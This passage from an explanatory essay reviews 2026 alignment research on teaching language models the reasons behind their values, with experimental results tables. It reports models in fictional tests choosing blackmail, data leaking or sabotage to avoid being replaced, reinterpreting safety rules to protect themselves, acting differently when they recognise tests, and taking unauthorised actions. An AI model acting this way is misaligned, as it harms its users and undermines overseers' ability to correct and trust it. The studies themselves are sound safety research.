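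Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data. Their spec explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model that knows little about its situation should not assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training examples were short conversations, quite unlike the test.

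The table shows how often two models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5. The evidence that they helped Qwen3 is weaker, because Baines and colleagues retested the released models and measured 14 percent with the examples alone and 11 percent with the documents added. For Qwen2.5 they measured 48 and 3 percent, close to the original figures.

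The advantage also depends on how many examples a model gets. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to do equally well. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions even without the documents. By then the test could no longer distinguish the two methods, though a harder one might. The result fits a simple explanation, that reasons make some norms more likely from the start and enough labels eventually make them likely too. Redesigned cases had a similar effect on the networks that learned the welfare benefit.

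Reasons might help only because they make the spec longer. To test this, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. One stated the rules without explanation, a second explained the values behind them, and a third divided them into many subrules. The explained and subdivided versions were equally long, and all the models received the same amount of training. Both longer specs reduced harmful actions and "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm.

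| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* gives an example of such misuse. A model decides that a rule meant to prevent irreversible actions also covers its own deletion. The rule's wording allows this reading, but an explanation of why the rule exists can exclude it. The Decoder adds that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, not just mention the two together. Specific guidance also worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

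### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes similar experiments on Anthropic's own models. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had sometimes chosen blackmail, sabotage of research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model had behaved well. They then tried to improve the explanations in these responses, and finally replaced the situations with different ones.

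In the replacement set, a user faces a moral dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to act for itself. Claude drafted each answer, then revised it with access to the relevant part of the constitution. The table gives data amounts in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
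| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| More data of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final revision | 3 million | 19% |

The second row is surprising because the model learned little from correctly labelled examples, each showing the right action in a situation very close to the test. Adding reasons to the responses helped far more.

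The advice data did equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour that resembled neither training set. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on situations like the test brought little improvement. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shows the same pattern. It had trained on situations close to the blackmail test and almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar settings.

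The researchers conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their comparisons support this but don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The system that revised the advice was given the constitution and could rewrite the whole answer, so the revised answers may also have been more careful, more specific or better suited to the user. A cleaner test would keep the advice and its quality constant and remove only the explanation.

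Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The stories were not about blackmail, but a large set of this material reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks meant to make the model harmless.

### Documents without later lessons

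OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, had found much less benefit. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose a good action. They trained a second copy on as many documents about systems that choose a bad one, and a third on neither set. The researchers then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

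On multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents, the three copies scored in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good behaviour and the copy trained on bad behaviour usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. On one benchmark that measures concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

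OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly have made AI alignment more prominent to the model, whichever example they set. If so, the model learned what the documents were about but not which example to follow.

OpenAI's result conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to. OpenAI deliberately left out later training on safe behaviour, so there were no labels for the documents to help interpret. Li and colleagues also found that the documents did much less without examples. OpenAI's documents were stories about particular choices. They explained why the AI avoided the alternative but did not teach a model spec. Still, the Claude models in the blackmail experiment behaved considerably better even though they were trained only on general conversation data after their documents. The type of document, the later training and the model could each account for the difference, and no study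 has varied them one at a time.

Practice can also have broad effects without such documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover.

### When a few labels contradict the reasons

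Baines and colleagues built an artificial world to test how firmly documents fix a norm. In it, a model acts as a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading voyages. One norm, the Charter, requires a crew to have enough skill, any necessary speciality and fewer than three voyages that week. Among qualified crews, the one with the fewest voyages that year has priority, followed by tie-breaks, and price is irrelevant. The other norm is to maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

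The researchers trained copies of a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, each on documents about one of the two norms and then on 8,192 examples in which both norms select the same crew. In a variant, they replaced 164 examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the opposite norm to the one in the documents. They tested each copy on separating cases.

| Norm in the documents | Followed it after ambiguous examples only | Followed it after 2 percent contrary examples |
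|---|---|---|
| The Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The first column of results supports the same conclusion as the cheese experiment, using a sharper test. The second column shows that 164 contrary labels overrode the effect of training on documents totalling 190 million tokens, counting repeats.

This is roughly what a sensible learner would do. With the contrary examples included, the profit norm fits all 8,192 labels and the Charter fits only 98 percent of them. Suppose the documents make the Charter a million times more probable than profit. When the two norms favour different crews, suppose a dispatcher following the Charter would choose the cheapest crew by mistake one time in ten, while one following profit would choose it nine times in ten. Each contrary example then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by nine, so seven of them outweigh the documents. The other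 8,028 examples make no difference, because both norms favour the same choice.

Whether this is a fault depends on which source is right. If the documents are mistaken, a developer should want the labels to correct them. But people's labels also contain errors, as Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies showed. Random errors would do less damage than 164 labels that all point the same way, because some would cancel out. However, the effect of the documents still weakened in both directions when Baines and colleagues used 10 percent of examples favouring each norm.

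The documents in this test mostly taught rules, so the test may understate the benefit of teaching reasons. They present the dispatcher's objective as applying the Charter exactly, and Li and colleagues found that bare rules work less well than explained ones. Baines and colleagues also repeated the office-agent experiment with models that Li and colleagues had trained on their explained spec. When 2 percent of the later examples showed the wrong behaviour, harmful actions by Qwen2.5 rose from 6 to 31 percent, compared with 65 percent without the documents. When 20 percent of the examples were contrary, harmful actions reached 67 percent, the same level as before the model was trained on the documents. Qwen3 returned to its earlier level only when 80 percent of the examples were contrary. Teaching the reasons therefore gave real protection, though in Qwen2.5 it did not last.

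Another experiment used only correct labels but left some rules out. Seven clauses of the Charter can decide which crew gets a voyage, and the labelled examples covered five of them. Every model learned those five, with or without the documents. For the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's adherence from 19 to 53 percent and that of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. So a model can learn something from documents about a rule that it has never seen in a labelled case, but much of the benefit came from the worked examples.

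### Which other values change?

Explaining one value to a model may also affect its other values. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, cite research in which training a model to be more empathetic made it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. They set out to measure such side effects and test whether they could be predicted before training.

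The researchers drew 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. For each of 49 of these values, they trained separate copies of four models to follow that value alone, using two training methods. They then tested each copy on thousands of situations in which two values recommend different actions. A side effect is a change in a model's support for a value other than the one it was trained on, and its score is the share of the possible gain or loss that occurred. For example, if a model supported honesty 60 percent of the time before training on another value and 80 percent afterwards, it gained 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, and the score is 0.5. If its support fell to 45 percent, it lost 15 of a possible 60 points, and the score is −0.25.

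Liu and colleagues found that the similarity between two values' descriptions was almost no help in predicting how training on one would affect the other. They measured similarity with a standard program, and its scores had a correlation of 0.05 with the observed side effects. The scores matched the side effects much better when the program compared examples of behaviour that supported or opposed each value.

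The best predictions came from activations, the numbers inside a network while it processes text. One method subtracts a model's average activations over responses that oppose a value from its average over responses that support it. Two values count as similar if these differences point in the same direction. The best such methods reached a correlation of 0.45. Any measure that assumes training on value A affects value B as much as training on B affects A could have reached at most about 0.89, because the two effects sometimes differ.

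The low figure for descriptions is a reason to doubt that a model will extend a written value as a reader would. People might still be able to predict the side effects, since the researchers used a program to compare the texts and didn't ask human readers. They had also removed near-duplicate values, which would have been the easiest to match by description. They didn't train the models on reasons, so the study doesn't show whether a good explanation would make side effects easier to predict.

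Activations were also useful for choosing sets of values. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated those values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models were better at returning when the values in their set had more similar activations, with a correlation of 0.43. The similarity of the values' descriptions had no significant relationship with how well models returned.

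### Reasons as more text to fit

Written reasons may not supply everything the labels lack, though these studies can be read optimistically as showing that they do. A model learns from a written reason by learning to predict text, and several habits could produce the same text. The model might come to act on the reason, or only to repeat it when asked. Instructions also need interpreting, as Kripke pointed out about addition, so they cannot by themselves determine how to handle new cases.

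Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about the traits it should have. Early versions could list the traits more accurately but did not reliably show them in conversation. Adding examples of the traits in use produced more dependable improvements, but the model also learned shortcuts from the examples. One set was meant to teach it to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

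Baines and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced the ambiguous examples with reinforcement learning. A model trained on the Charter documents often reasoned about the Charter before answering, and sometimes quoted it, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Kutasov and colleagues reply that their models had to some extent internalised the constitution. Models that recalled more of its content also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and chose blackmail less often. This is encouraging, but the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved recall and behaviour separately. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The researchers take this as a sign that training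 had not fully attached the constitution's values to the model's own character.

### Whose reasons?

Teaching the reasons also requires someone to know the right ones beforehand. The method in the cheese experiment could attach either value to the same preferences, and nothing in the training favoured the better one.

Kidney allocation shows why this is difficult. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed counted heavy drinking against a patient because they saw it as a risk to the new kidney, and others because they saw it as misconduct. The two groups could label many cases identically. They might disagree about a patient who drank heavily for years and then stopped for good, since the risk to the kidney would be lower but the past conduct would be the same. A developer who adds one of these reasons to the labels is also choosing how to judge that patient, perhaps without noticing.

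Developers can supply a few reasons more easily than a verdict for every possible case. People can also object to a published reason more easily than to a pattern hidden in thousands of labels. Li and colleagues propose comparing specs by experiment, so that developers rely less on philosophical argument when deciding how to write them. These experiments can show which spec a model follows most reliably in new situations, but not whether that spec is right, because researchers must already have a standard of good behaviour to score the results.

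### What the tests can reveal

Even if the reasons are right, a developer has to find out whether the model learned them, and talking to the model can be misleading. In the dispatch experiment, one model followed the Charter 90 percent of the time and another 13 percent, but only separating cases revealed the difference. The two models knew the Charter's clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit.

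Tests of behaviour have a related weakness when developers use them to guide training. Writing about Claude 4 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that if a company adjusts a model until it passes a set of tests, the released model is guaranteed to pass them. The result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. OpenAI raises the possibility that training on documents about alignment makes models better at recognising tests without making them better behaved.

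Anthropic's main answer is to use tests that differ from the training data, as it did with the advice examples. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good values because Anthropic had trained it on similar situations. Later models were not trained on those situations, so their scores are more informative.

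Anthropic acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out situations where Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that newer Claude models still sometimes took unauthorised actions in new simulated settings. They warn that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.
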